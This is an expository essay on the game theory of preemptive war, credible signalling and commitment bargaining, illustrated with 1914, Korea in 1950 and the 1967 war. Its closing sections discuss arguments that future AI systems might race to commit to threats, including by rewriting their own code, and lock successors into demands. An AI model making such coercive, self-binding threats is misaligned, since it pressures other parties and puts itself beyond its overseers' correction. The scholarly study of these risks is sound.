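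The message works even though every aggressor sends it, because the fairly tough have identified themselves. But this requires aggressors to be rare and some sides to be sufficiently reluctant to attack. Even then, a normal side that holds back will sometimes be attacked. Both sides can also always treat the messages as meaningless, and then talk has no effect.

A third party can make things worse by sending a public message. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies an extremist whose message both leaders see. When each leader's aggression comes from fear of the other, a hawkish extremist can make both act more aggressively, leaving both worse off. The message, which might be a provocative act, can do this by making each leader expect a tougher response from the other, even if what they want stays the same. According to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for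 Peace*, the model predicts that hawkish extremists will provoke relatively dovish leaders, since a hawkish leader is already on their side. A provocation may therefore be evidence that the leader it targets was inclined toward restraint.

### Fear and chicken call for opposite responses

In the game of chicken, by contrast, each side wants to press forward if it expects the other to give way. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers race toward each other to see who will swerve. Suppose mutual waiting is still worth 4 to each side, but pressing forward is worth 5 if the rival gives way, giving way to a rival that presses forward is worth 2, and a collision is worth −4. Pressing forward is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival will do the same is *below* one seventh.

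Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will act, and a show of toughness by A raises that estimate to 20%. In this game of chicken, the show of toughness protects A, because B now gives way instead of pressing forward. In the assurance game where being struck while waiting is worth −4, it leads B to attack instead of waiting.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyzes disputes in which each side can seize territory and dare the other to respond. It finds that fear drives these disputes when moving first gives a large military advantage and a conflict would do the two sides little harm. If a conflict would do them great harm, the dispute resembles a game of chicken, because the side that faces a seizure would rather concede than fight. In that case, a hawkish extremist can't start a spiral of fear, but a pacifist may prevent a conflict by persuading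 one side to back down.

Nuclear rivals aren't always playing chicken. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a side that makes no challenge can always avoid a conflict by conceding. But they note that if sides feared a surprise attack that led automatically to war, and if conflict were very damaging and moving first gave a large advantage, the result could be a game of fear. Someone judging a dispute therefore has to ask whether a side that holds back will still be able to concede.

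### Why more weapons can help or hurt

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that the usual case for deterrence, that weapons make war more painful and therefore less attractive, is incomplete if the two sides can't be sure they see the situation in the same way. The paper separates the predatory motive for attack, which is what a side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, from the preemptive motive, which is what it would save by attacking a rival that is about to attack.

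If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as the predatory motive isn't strong enough to make attacking worthwhile. Suppose instead that each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. A side that is close to attacking now has to consider that its rival may have a lower estimate and be about to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that even when the errors are tiny, peace between evenly matched sides lasts only if a side loses more by attacking a peaceful rival than by waiting when its rival attacks. In the assurance game, this means waiting must still be the better choice when the rival has a 50% chance of attacking.

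The table shows how this condition can fail and then hold again as both sides acquire more destructive weapons. The numbers are illustrative, and lasting peace is worth 4 throughout.

| Weapons on both sides | Strike a waiting rival | Both strike | Be struck while waiting | Waiting is best if the chance of attack is below | Does peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 67% | Yes |
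| Intermediate | 2.8 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 38% | No |
| Very destructive | −9.0 | −9.5 | −10.0 | 96% | Yes |

Each step up in the weapons' destructiveness makes every kind of war worse and weakens the predatory motive. But the intermediate weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, so they make a frightened side more eager to strike first. With the most destructive weapons, it hardly matters who strikes first, so neither predation nor fear remains a motive to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could reconcile the view that nuclear weapons helped prevent open war between the Cold War powers with the view that semi-automatic rifles have fueled civil wars in Africa. They show that their model fits both views, but they don't test it against data.

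Arming one side more heavily always strengthens its predatory motive, but it can weaken both sides' preemptive motives, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain from launching one. Unequal rivals may therefore stay at peace when equal ones would fight, as long as the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable.

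Promising to send peacekeepers can help preserve peace even if they would arrive late. Without fear of a surprise attack, the promise would only encourage attackers, by shortening the painful war that follows their initial gains. When each side fears a surprise attack, the promise also limits how much each could lose by not attacking first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that this benefit can outweigh the encouragement to attack when the victim of the first attack would otherwise keep falling further behind. If the victim can recover and retaliate, a sufficiently late intervention makes peace harder to sustain.

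### Does game theory predict a first strike?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, even though fear can lead rational rivals to attack. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) argues that game theory fails to explain why. He treats the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game that Fearon's two gunslingers face, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. He reasons that a rational side that cares only about itself should strike as long as it has some chance of destroying the rival's weapons or its will to respond.

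Field attributes this view to the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, who wanted to attack the Soviet Union at once. Von Neumann is supposed to have asked, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?" Field doubts that a purely rational victim would retaliate, since destroying the enemy's cities would not bring back its own. He concludes that deterrence worked because people are not entirely rational or self-interested. They are reluctant to strike first, and inclined to hit back even when they gain nothing.

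Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that Field chose the wrong game. He cites the writer William Poundstone, who judged that von Neumann probably never thought of the conflict explicitly as a prisoner's dilemma. More importantly, the standard version of that game ends after each side makes one choice, so neither side can retaliate.

Zagare keeps the same preferences but gives a side that is attacked the chance to respond. Each side ranks winning at 4, peace at 3, war at 2 and losing at 1. A side that has been attacked will hit back, because it prefers war to losing. Its rival can therefore expect 2 from attacking and 3 from waiting, so peace is a rational outcome. Mutual attack is also rational, because a side that is certain of being attacked gains nothing by waiting. So in this case a first strike is consistent with game theory, but the theory doesn't predict one.

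Zagare's argument depends on the victim being able and willing to retaliate. If his rankings are treated as payoffs, and a first strike has a probability *q* of leaving the victim unable to retaliate, attacking is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*). This is more than the 3 that peace is worth if *q* is above one half. Zagare reports that peace can still be rational when each side is unsure whether the other would retaliate, but he grants that this doesn't make peace robust.

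Field's two claims about willingness are inconsistent. If a victim would rather submit than fight a nuclear war, the game is chicken, not a prisoner's dilemma. If it would rather fight, its threat to retaliate is credible. Zagare is therefore right that Field hasn't shown deterrence to be irrational. But the absence of a nuclear war can't show whose explanation is better, since both would expect it.

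Zagare's game also leaves out the advantage of surprise that worried Schelling, because war is worth 2 to each side whoever starts it. Suppose instead that the attacker gets 2.3 and the victim 1.7, with 2 for each if they attack together. The two sides are then back in an assurance game, and each does best to wait only if the chance that the other will attack is below 70%.

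## How a signal of intent can bring on an attack

In an assurance game, a side waits only while it thinks the chance that its rival will attack is below some limit. The rival's signals affect that estimate, and some also change the limit. A signal intended to keep the peace can therefore give the other side a reason to strike first. This can happen in four ways.

| The signal | What the sender means | What the rival infers | What changes in the tests |
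|---|---|---|---|
| is also a preparation | We will fight if you push us | Their attack would now be more likely to succeed | The first-strike advantage grows |
| announces a date | By then we will be safe | After that we will be at their mercy | The expected power shift grows or becomes more certain |
| suits both defense and attack | We are protecting ourselves | They may be about to attack us | The perceived chance of attack rises |
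| removes the sender's freedom to stop | We can't back down, so you must | Holding back may not keep us safe | The chance of attack rises even if the rival complies |

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, reduces the decision to strike first to two estimates: how certain an enemy attack is, and how much better it would be to strike first than to let the enemy do so. Each kind of signal in the table raises at least one of these estimates. A single act can belong in several rows, which is partly why historians still argue about the crises of 1914, 1950 and 1967.

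### When showing resolve means getting ready to attack

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary, with German support, prepared to punish Serbia for the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne. Russia, an ally of France, supported Serbia. On July 24 and 25 the Russian government decided on measures that would let it mobilize (call up its reserves and move its army to the frontier) faster. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg reports that the government's most influential member wanted to show Germany that Russia would make no more concessions, and also wanted Russia to be ready if Germany attacked.

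Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Most of the German army would go west and try to defeat France before the Russians were ready, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, wrote on July 28 that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us".

The preemption test shows why such measures are dangerous. Suppose A, one of the two states dividing a prize, starts a ten-day mobilization, perhaps only to look serious. If B attacks today, it wins with probability 0.55, as before. If B waits and A attacks with its whole army in place, B's chance of winning falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The first-strike advantage has grown from 10 percentage points to 25, which is more than the two sides' combined war costs of 20, so no division of the prize will keep the peace.

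The same measures can also work as intended. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed that Russia was bluffing. On July 29 he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization against Austria, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg therefore calls military preparations a "two-edged sword", since they can convince a rival that it must negotiate or that it should fight while it still can. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, and Germany declared war two days later.

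It is a warning sign when a rival's officers start counting the days they are losing, as Moltke did in his memorandum. A further show of resolve is then likely to increase the pressure on their government to act.

### Did mobilization force the war of 1914?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable", and Barbara Tuchman described leaders who tried to back away while military schedules dragged them forward. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement. But he points out that the process had started only because earlier military measures made war a real danger.

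Other historians think the order of the mobilizations hardly matters. Fritz Fischer, who held Germany primarily responsible for the war, argued that Germany would have fought anyway and welcomed Russia's mobilization as a pretext. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. He thinks France and Russia mobilized only because they expected war within days. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk". Bethmann backed a local war in the Balkans, knowing it might spread, because he hoped to split the countries aligned against Germany. Russia's general mobilization helped make that gamble fail.

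This dispute is largely about Germany's type. If Copeland is right, Germany was not in an assurance game, and more careful Russian signals would at most have delayed the war. Bethmann's demand to Austria is hard to reconcile with a settled preference for war, though Fischer's supporters can reply that German leaders wanted Russia to take the blame. The evidence that mobilization determined when the war began is much stronger than the evidence that it turned a stable peace into a war.

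Better evidence supports the view that belief in the advantage of attacking first created the hurry. Van Evera (1984) notes that machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares the armies with the navies. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications would protect a fleet in its harbor, so each navy prepared to defend itself and none rushed to attack. The governments and their quarrels were the same on land and at sea, so the expected advantage of attacking probably explains why only the armies hurried.

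### Dates that tell a rival when its chance will end

A rival that sees no immediate danger may still attack if it learns when its position will become hopeless. German leaders expected Russia's rearmament to peak in 1917. Moltke thought Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years, and Bethmann later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

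Russian boasting made this worse. In June 1914 the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, was behind a newspaper article called "Russia is Ready, France Must Be Also", which caused a stir in Germany. During the July crisis he took a hard line in official meetings while quietly making sure that the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, knew how weak Russia was.

In the power-shift test, A would not quite go to war over an even chance of losing ten percentage points, because the expected loss is only five. Suppose B announces that its weapons program is fully funded and will certainly be ready on time, perhaps to impress its own voters or to persuade A that resistance is pointless. If A believes this, its expected loss rises to ten points. If A also thinks B will later concede only the minimum, it does better to fight.

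A hostile signal can have a similar effect without changing anyone's estimate of future strength. Trachtenberg suggests that a state may infer from its rival's hostility now that the rival will be impossible to live with once it is stronger. In the earlier example, a fall in A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5 led to war only if B would later concede only the minimum. With those numbers, A fights once it is more than about 78% sure that B will concede only the minimum. A threat or an insult from B today could make A that sure.

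The historian Stephen Schuker doubts that Germany's fears were reasonable. He argues that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. But an unreasonable fear can still cause a war, and someone judging a rival should take it seriously when the rival's officials start naming a year after which they could no longer win.

An ultimatum also sets a deadline, usually only hours or days away. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought ultimatums far too dangerous to give because they were likely to provoke a preemptive strike. Jervis replies that this assumes striking first is always an advantage. If the side that receives the ultimatum would do better to fight from prepared defenses, it can use the time to build them.

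### Arms that suit both defense and attack

Many of the things states do to become more secure make other states less secure, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbors, but states often have no equivalent. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be for attack. Jervis thinks the British were only partly right, because they overlooked how vulnerable their own navy had made Germany.

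This kind of fear can limit which options people consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railroad toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favored building. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the weapons for each look the same. A peaceful state then has to arm like an aggressor, so its neighbors can't tell which it is. The danger also depends on how much a state would lose by trusting the wrong rival. A state that can survive a surprise attack has time to see what its rival will do, while a vulnerable one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about upheavals in Europe because it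 was an island, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' politics.

The assurance game shows how such a mobilization can end a stable standoff. Suppose B puts the chance that A will attack at 12%. With the original payoffs, B waits as long as that chance is below 50%. A then sends troops to the border to protect itself. B can't tell whether they are there to defend or to attack, so its estimate doubles to 24%. The troops could also do much more damage in a surprise attack, so B's payoff from being struck while waiting falls from 0 to −4.

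| What A's mobilization changes | B's estimate of the chance of attack | B waits if the chance is below | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 50% | Wait |
| Only B's estimate | 24% | 50% | Wait |
| Only the damage from a surprise attack | 12% | 17% | Wait |
| Both | 24% | 17% | Strike |
| Both, but B would also gain less by striking first | 24% | 29% | Wait |

Neither change alone would make B attack. Together they make striking worth 2.52 to B and waiting only 2.08. A should then expect an attack and has reason to strike as well, although both sides would still prefer that neither did.

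In the last row, A has also dispersed or dug in its forces, so striking A while it waits is worth 2 to B instead of 3. That is enough to restore peace, even though B is as suspicious and vulnerable as in the row above. Before sending troops to a border, a state should therefore ask whether they will be harder to destroy there or just a better target. A warning sign is that the state insists its deployment is defensive but can't name any feature that would make an attack harder.

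### Korea, 1950: an assurance and an advancing army

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Two days later President Harry Truman announced that he was sending the Seventh Fleet to the strait between China and Taiwan, the last refuge of the government that the Chinese Communists had defeated in 1949. China's new leaders called this an intervention in their internal affairs. *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (Kim 2016) reports that rumors of a third world war spread across the country, and that people in large cities withdrew cash from banks and rushed to buy rice and penicillin.

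In September an American landing at Incheon reversed the course of the war, and Truman allowed the mainly American United Nations forces to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. American officials assured China that they respected its sovereignty, and they seem to have meant it. In a memo drafted for the National Security Council in late July, Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that the United States wanted to avoid hostilities with Chinese forces (Ovodenko 2007, *(Mis)interpreting Threats*).

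But an army that had come to unify Korea could also be used against China, whose industrial center lay just across the border. The Chinese general Peng Dehuai warned that if American troops reached the Yalu River, which marks that border, they could find an excuse to attack at any time. In August, Gao Gang, who commanded the region next to Korea, had asked his officers whether they should let the Americans occupy Korea and attack China, or fight them first, outside Chinese territory. Assurances that the Americans would respect the border could do little to ease this concern, because they would not bind whoever commanded that army later.

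China's own signal also failed. In the early hours of October 3 Zhou Enlai, the premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would send troops if United Nations forces crossed the parallel. Acheson thought this was probably a bluff. He told British officials the next day that hesitation and timidity would be the greater risk, and that it was "too late to stop this process". In the terms of the previous section, Acheson was playing chicken while China was playing an assurance game.

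American officials had several reasons to discount the warning. They had noticed Chinese troops gathering near the border by early September, and when the troops did nothing, they became more confident that China would stay out. They thought the best moment for China to intervene had been the summer, when United Nations forces held only a small area around Busan. Many of them also distrusted the ambassador, and they had no reliable channel to Beijing. Zhou's warning may have come too late partly because Mao Zedong had ordered his colleagues on September 21 not to tell anybody that China intended to send troops.

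Ovodenko shows that the Americans did consider the evidence. Reports for the National Security Council barely mentioned Chinese intervention in early July, but by late August they called it a "strong" possibility. A small group in the State Department took the threats seriously, but the prevailing view was that China would increase its covert help and not fully enter the war.

Historians disagree about whether better signals could have kept China out. In 1960 Allen Whiting argued that China intervened reluctantly because it felt threatened, and for decades most Western scholars thought it would have stayed out if the advance had stopped at the parallel. Chen Jian later gave more weight to Mao's revolutionary ambitions. Shen Zhihua argues that Mao wanted Soviet security guarantees and economic help.

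Kim's evidence counts against all of these accounts. Mao was eager to send troops in July and August, before anyone had crossed the parallel, yet he told Stalin on October 2 and again on October 12 that China would not fight. (The first message is disputed, partly because the Russian and Chinese records of what Mao told Stalin that month differ, as the Wilson Center has pointed out.) The Chinese leadership reversed itself on October 13, which Kim attributes to Peng's judgment that the Americans would halt if Chinese troops took up positions in the northern mountains. Mao then wrote that China could hold the area and gain time to train "without engaging in fighting".

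If Kim is right, China's entry into the war was itself an attempt at deterrence. It was unlikely to deter officials who already expected China to send covert help, since they could interpret the first Chinese troops as that help. The case for blaming the American advance is still fairly strong, because Mao's last decision was about how to stop it. But his eagerness in the summer makes it doubtful that any assurance about the border would have been enough.

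### Signals that the sender can't call off

A government that stakes its reputation in public, or lets local commanders decide when to fire, can deter a rival that is thinking of starting a conflict. The same steps can also convince a cautious rival that war may come even if it holds back, which gives it more reason to attack first.

Suppose there are ten posts along the border between A and B, and each has a 2% chance of a shooting incident this month. If A's government decides how to respond and would go to war over one incident in four, the chance of war is about 5%. B waits, even when its limit is 17%. Now A announces that any shot will bring an immediate, full-scale attack. If B believes this, the chance of war rises to about 18%, because that is the chance of at least one incident. B then does better to strike first, although A's threat has become more credible and B had no plans to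 provoke it. (This assumes that B can't prevent the incidents. If it can, the threat gives it a good reason to control its soldiers.)

Baliga and Sjöström give two historical examples of local forces starting wars that their governments hadn't planned. In the 1750s France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts in the disputed Ohio Valley to support their claims. Local commanders' decisions led to clashes, and neither government found a way to back down. In 1962 Chinese and Indian border forces drifted into war in much the same way, along a frontier the two countries had never jointly defined.

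Public commitments played a larger part in the weeks before the war of June 1967. In mid-May the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, openly moved his army into the Sinai desert, next to Israel, and asked the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave. He probably wanted to deter an attack on Syria and to restore his standing among Arab states. On May 22 he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel had said for ten years that it would treat such a closure as grounds for war.

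Each government had now made it humiliating for itself to back down. Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt on May 30, which made Israel's position look worse. Israel had also called up its reserves and couldn't keep so many people away from their jobs for long. On June 5 its aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

RAND describes Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the archetypal preemptive attack, but historians dispute whether Egypt was about to strike. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. But Egyptian commanders had prepared an attack for late May, which Nasser canceled.

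Israel could have acted out of fear even if Nasser did not intend to attack. In the assurance game, Israeli leaders would strike first if they thought the chance of an Egyptian attack was above their threshold, which was low because aircraft on open runways are so vulnerable to a first strike. A stronger objection to calling the war preemptive is that American intelligence expected Israel to win even if Egypt attacked first. If Israel's leaders agreed, they may have worried more about the blockade, the cost of staying mobilized and what their rivals would conclude if Israel did not act on a public warning. The closing of the straits would then have mattered more than the army in Sinai.

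Even a considerable military advantage from striking first didn't always lead Israel to attack. RAND notes that Israel chose not to preempt Egypt in October 1973 because it thought the political damage from attacking first outweighed that advantage.

One way to spot this danger is to ask who could still cancel the response after an incident, and how quickly. If nobody could, or if officials say that events are already in motion, as Acheson did in 1950, the rival has less to gain from holding back.

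### When secrecy is what alarms the rival

A state might prepare quietly because it seems safer, as Russia tried to do in 1914. Its leaders hoped to get as far as they could before Germany responded. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended using clever diplomacy to lull the enemy's fears during such preparations. On July 29 Sazonov solemnly but falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day, the French advised the Russians to claim they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

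German military intelligence found out much of what the Russians were doing in secret. Trachtenberg argues that the secrecy shows the Russians knew their measures were risky, since they could have taken harmless ones openly. German officers could draw the same conclusion, and they also had less reason to believe anything Sazonov said next.

Suppose B again thinks there is a 12% chance that A plans to attack. B expects a state that plans to attack to hide its preparations 90% of the time, and a peaceful but nervous one to hide them 30% of the time. If B discovers hidden preparations, it should raise its estimate to about 29%, well above a limit of 17%. If A had announced the same preparations, B's estimate would have fallen to about 2%. The real benefit of openness would be smaller, because an aggressor that understood this reasoning would sometimes announce its preparations too.

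Silence can be alarming for the same reason. If a state has always told its neighbor about military exercises and then stops, the neighbor has to ask what has changed. Suspicion alone can bring on an attack, even when it is mistaken, as Debs and Monteiro found with hidden weapons programs.

Openness about its military measures would not have solved Russia's problem in 1914, however. It could have made Russia's intentions clearer, but the German generals were concerned with how much time they had left, and an announcement would only have told them sooner that it was running out. To reassure them, Russia would have had to change the measures themselves, perhaps by strengthening its border defenses before doing anything that would help its army invade Germany.

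## When each side hurries to commit first

A government that gives up its freedom to back down may frighten its rival into attacking. Or it may get its way, because the rival must now choose between yielding and a conflict neither side wants. Committing first then gives an advantage like that of striking first, so both sides have reason to hurry. If they hurry enough, each may commit before learning that the other has.

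Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained the advantage of committing first with the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it, but the buyer wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

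Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But suppose the two sides bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although many prices would have suited both. It helps a bargainer if the other side knows he can't be reached, because news of a commitment can't deter someone who never receives it.

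Real commitments are usually weaker. The seller could pay the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, since the third person will collect nothing if the buyer holds out. Union leaders and governments more often stir up their members or voters until any concession would ruin the leaders or the government. Schelling warned that neither side can then tell exactly how strong the commitment is, and that it may demand more than the other side is able to concede.

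### How often two commitments clash

Suppose A and B play a game of chicken over how to split 10. If neither commits, they get 5 each. If only one commits, that side gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both commit, they get nothing.

If B commits with probability *p*, committing is worth 7(1 − *p*) to A and holding back is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. Committing is better for A when *p* is below 0.4.

The game has two equilibria (patterns of behavior in which neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone) where one side commits and the other yields, and each side prefers the one where the other yields. If the sides have no way to tell who should yield, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each commits with probability 0.4. There is then a 16% chance that both commit, and each side's expected payoff is 4.2 instead of 5.

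The result is worse if a lone committer takes more.

| What a lone committer takes | Chance that each side commits | Chance that both commit | What each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

A side that commits alone gains more from a larger demand. But a larger demand also leaves the rival with less to lose from a clash, so the rival is more willing to risk one. A side that means to commit first should therefore leave its rival a share worth keeping.

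### Commitments that might not hold

Bargaining can end in disagreement even when commitments often fail. The economist Vincent Crawford showed this in 1982, in a model where each side knows its own cost of backing down but not its rival's. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) explains that disagreement can occur in this model, and that no equilibrium rules it out when high costs are unlikely.

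The example helps to explain why. Suppose each attempt to commit has a 30% chance of holding, and a failed attempt carries no penalty. Even if A is sure that B will try, B has only a 30% chance of ending up committed. That is below 40%, so A should try too. Both sides therefore always try, their commitments clash 9% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is 4.55.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher result in 2008, for commitments that take very little effort and can claim the whole prize. If each attempt holds with probability *q* below 1, both sides try to commit and end in conflict with probability *q*². With *q* at 0.8, they clash 64% of the time and each expects about 1.8. A side that held back would expect only 1, because its rival would usually take everything. If attempts never fail, there are also equilibria in which one side takes everything without a fight,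 since its rival gains nothing from the effort of making a commitment that is certain to clash. A little doubt about whether commitments will hold removes these peaceful but very unequal outcomes.

*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargaining in which commitments wear off at random and negotiators can make new ones. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms.

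More parties make the problem worse if all have to agree. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a wasteful equilibrium always exists under a unanimity rule, and an efficient one exists only if there are few enough parties and commitments are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who commits to an excessive demand.

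People given the power to commit can be much more moderate than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One proposed a division, and the other could accept or refuse it. A refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. When only responders could commit in advance to a minimum, they typically demanded about half, not the 10 euros that theory predicted. When both sides could commit at the same time, both mostly chose about half, and in the late rounds they lost almost none of the money to disagreement, whereas costly refusals continued when neither side could commit.

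The stakes were small, and an even split is an obvious way to divide cash. States that dispute a border seldom have such an obvious solution. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to.

### Commitments that the rival may not see

Committing first helps only if the rival finds out in time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the first move eliminates the advantage. The table shows the payoffs in his example, as Turocy (2016) presents them in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. A's payoff is listed first, and the moves are renamed to suit a dispute.

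| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A takes a tough line | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A takes a mild line | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Taking the tough line lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B does. A benefits from it only because B would rather give way to a tough A, and B's giving way raises A's payoff by 2. A therefore takes the tough line and gets 5 if B sees the move perfectly, but takes the mild line and gets 4 if B sees nothing.

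Now suppose B gets a report of A's move that is right 99% of the time. If B were certain that A was tough, it would dismiss a report of mildness as an error and give way anyway. But then A could be mild and get a payoff of 6, so B can't be certain that A was tough. If neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium is for A to be mild and B to stand firm whatever the report.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out randomized choices. There is also an equilibrium in which A is tough 99% of the time, and B gives way whenever the report is "tough" and about half the time when it is "mild". A's expected payoff is then about 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time.

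Huck and Müller (1998) tried a similar game with students in Berlin in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The second mover received the first mover's choice in a sealed envelope, with a report of that choice on the outside. When 1% of reports were wrong, 19 of 20 first movers chose the committed move by the fifth round. When 10% were wrong, only 7 of 20 chose it in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. Second movers generally believed the reports, and stood firm against a report of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases.

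This is good evidence that people with some practice don't reason as Bagwell's result requires. The theory is less settled. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2000) examined a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes and found that they often favored Bagwell's equilibrium over its rival. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that a small cost of looking can undermine commitment as much as a misleading report can. If B is sure what A has done, B has no reason to look, and if B won't look, A gains nothing by committing.

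Poor visibility therefore does not reliably stop the sides from hurrying to commit, and it can itself lead to conflict. *Unobserved Offers in Bargaining* finds that even when both sides know each other's preferences, conflict can occur if one sees the other's claim imperfectly, and that the risk rises as the claim becomes harder to see. When both sides make claims, each is better off if its rival sees its claims clearly while it sees the rival's poorly, so each has a reason to announce its own position clearly and avoid learning the other's.

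### Committing before thinking

A side in a hurry may commit itself before it has worked out what to demand. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues this about agents that choose only by expected consequences, mainly with future AI systems in mind. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they usually give in to a credible threat, however unfairly it came about.

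The outcome of this race depends on what each agent learns before it commits. An agent gives way to the commitments it already knows about when it makes its own, so finding out more about a rival can weaken the agent's own position. All the agents would do better if they all learned and thought for longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier.

*The Commitment Races problem* illustrates the danger with two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. They define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

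Suppose A and B are splitting 10 again, but B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each side 5, because that split has the highest product, 25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.7 and B about 3.3, so that each receives two thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 11.7. Each thinks its own demand is fair and has promised to punish the other for asking for more than a fair share.

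Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to be early may make agents commit before they are clever enough to foresee this and choose better commitments. He answers the objection that people seldom fight over threats today by saying that software, unlike people, might bind itself by altering its own code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't commit to it. He describes his claims as "weakly held" and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

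The argument also holds only if enough rivals will give way. In the original split, committing to 7 is no longer worthwhile once the chance of meeting a rival that has bound itself not to yield is above 40%. An agent that expects to meet many stubborn rivals has little reason to hurry to commit first. But stubborn rivals can still fight one another if they disagree about what is fair.

A promise to withdraw doesn't help if only one side makes it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) considers two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand. Either could commit to drop its demand on discovering a clash, but its rival could then safely demand more. In the split of 10, B would take 7 every time. If an outside authority canceled both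 commitments whenever they clashed, both sides would commit and both would still get 5.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A better remedy is for a side to commit to accepting an even split but refusing if the other side demands more than half. If B has made this commitment and A knows it, A gets 5 by accepting half and nothing by demanding 7. Two sides that both make this commitment can also still agree on an even split, which they can't do if both insist on 7.

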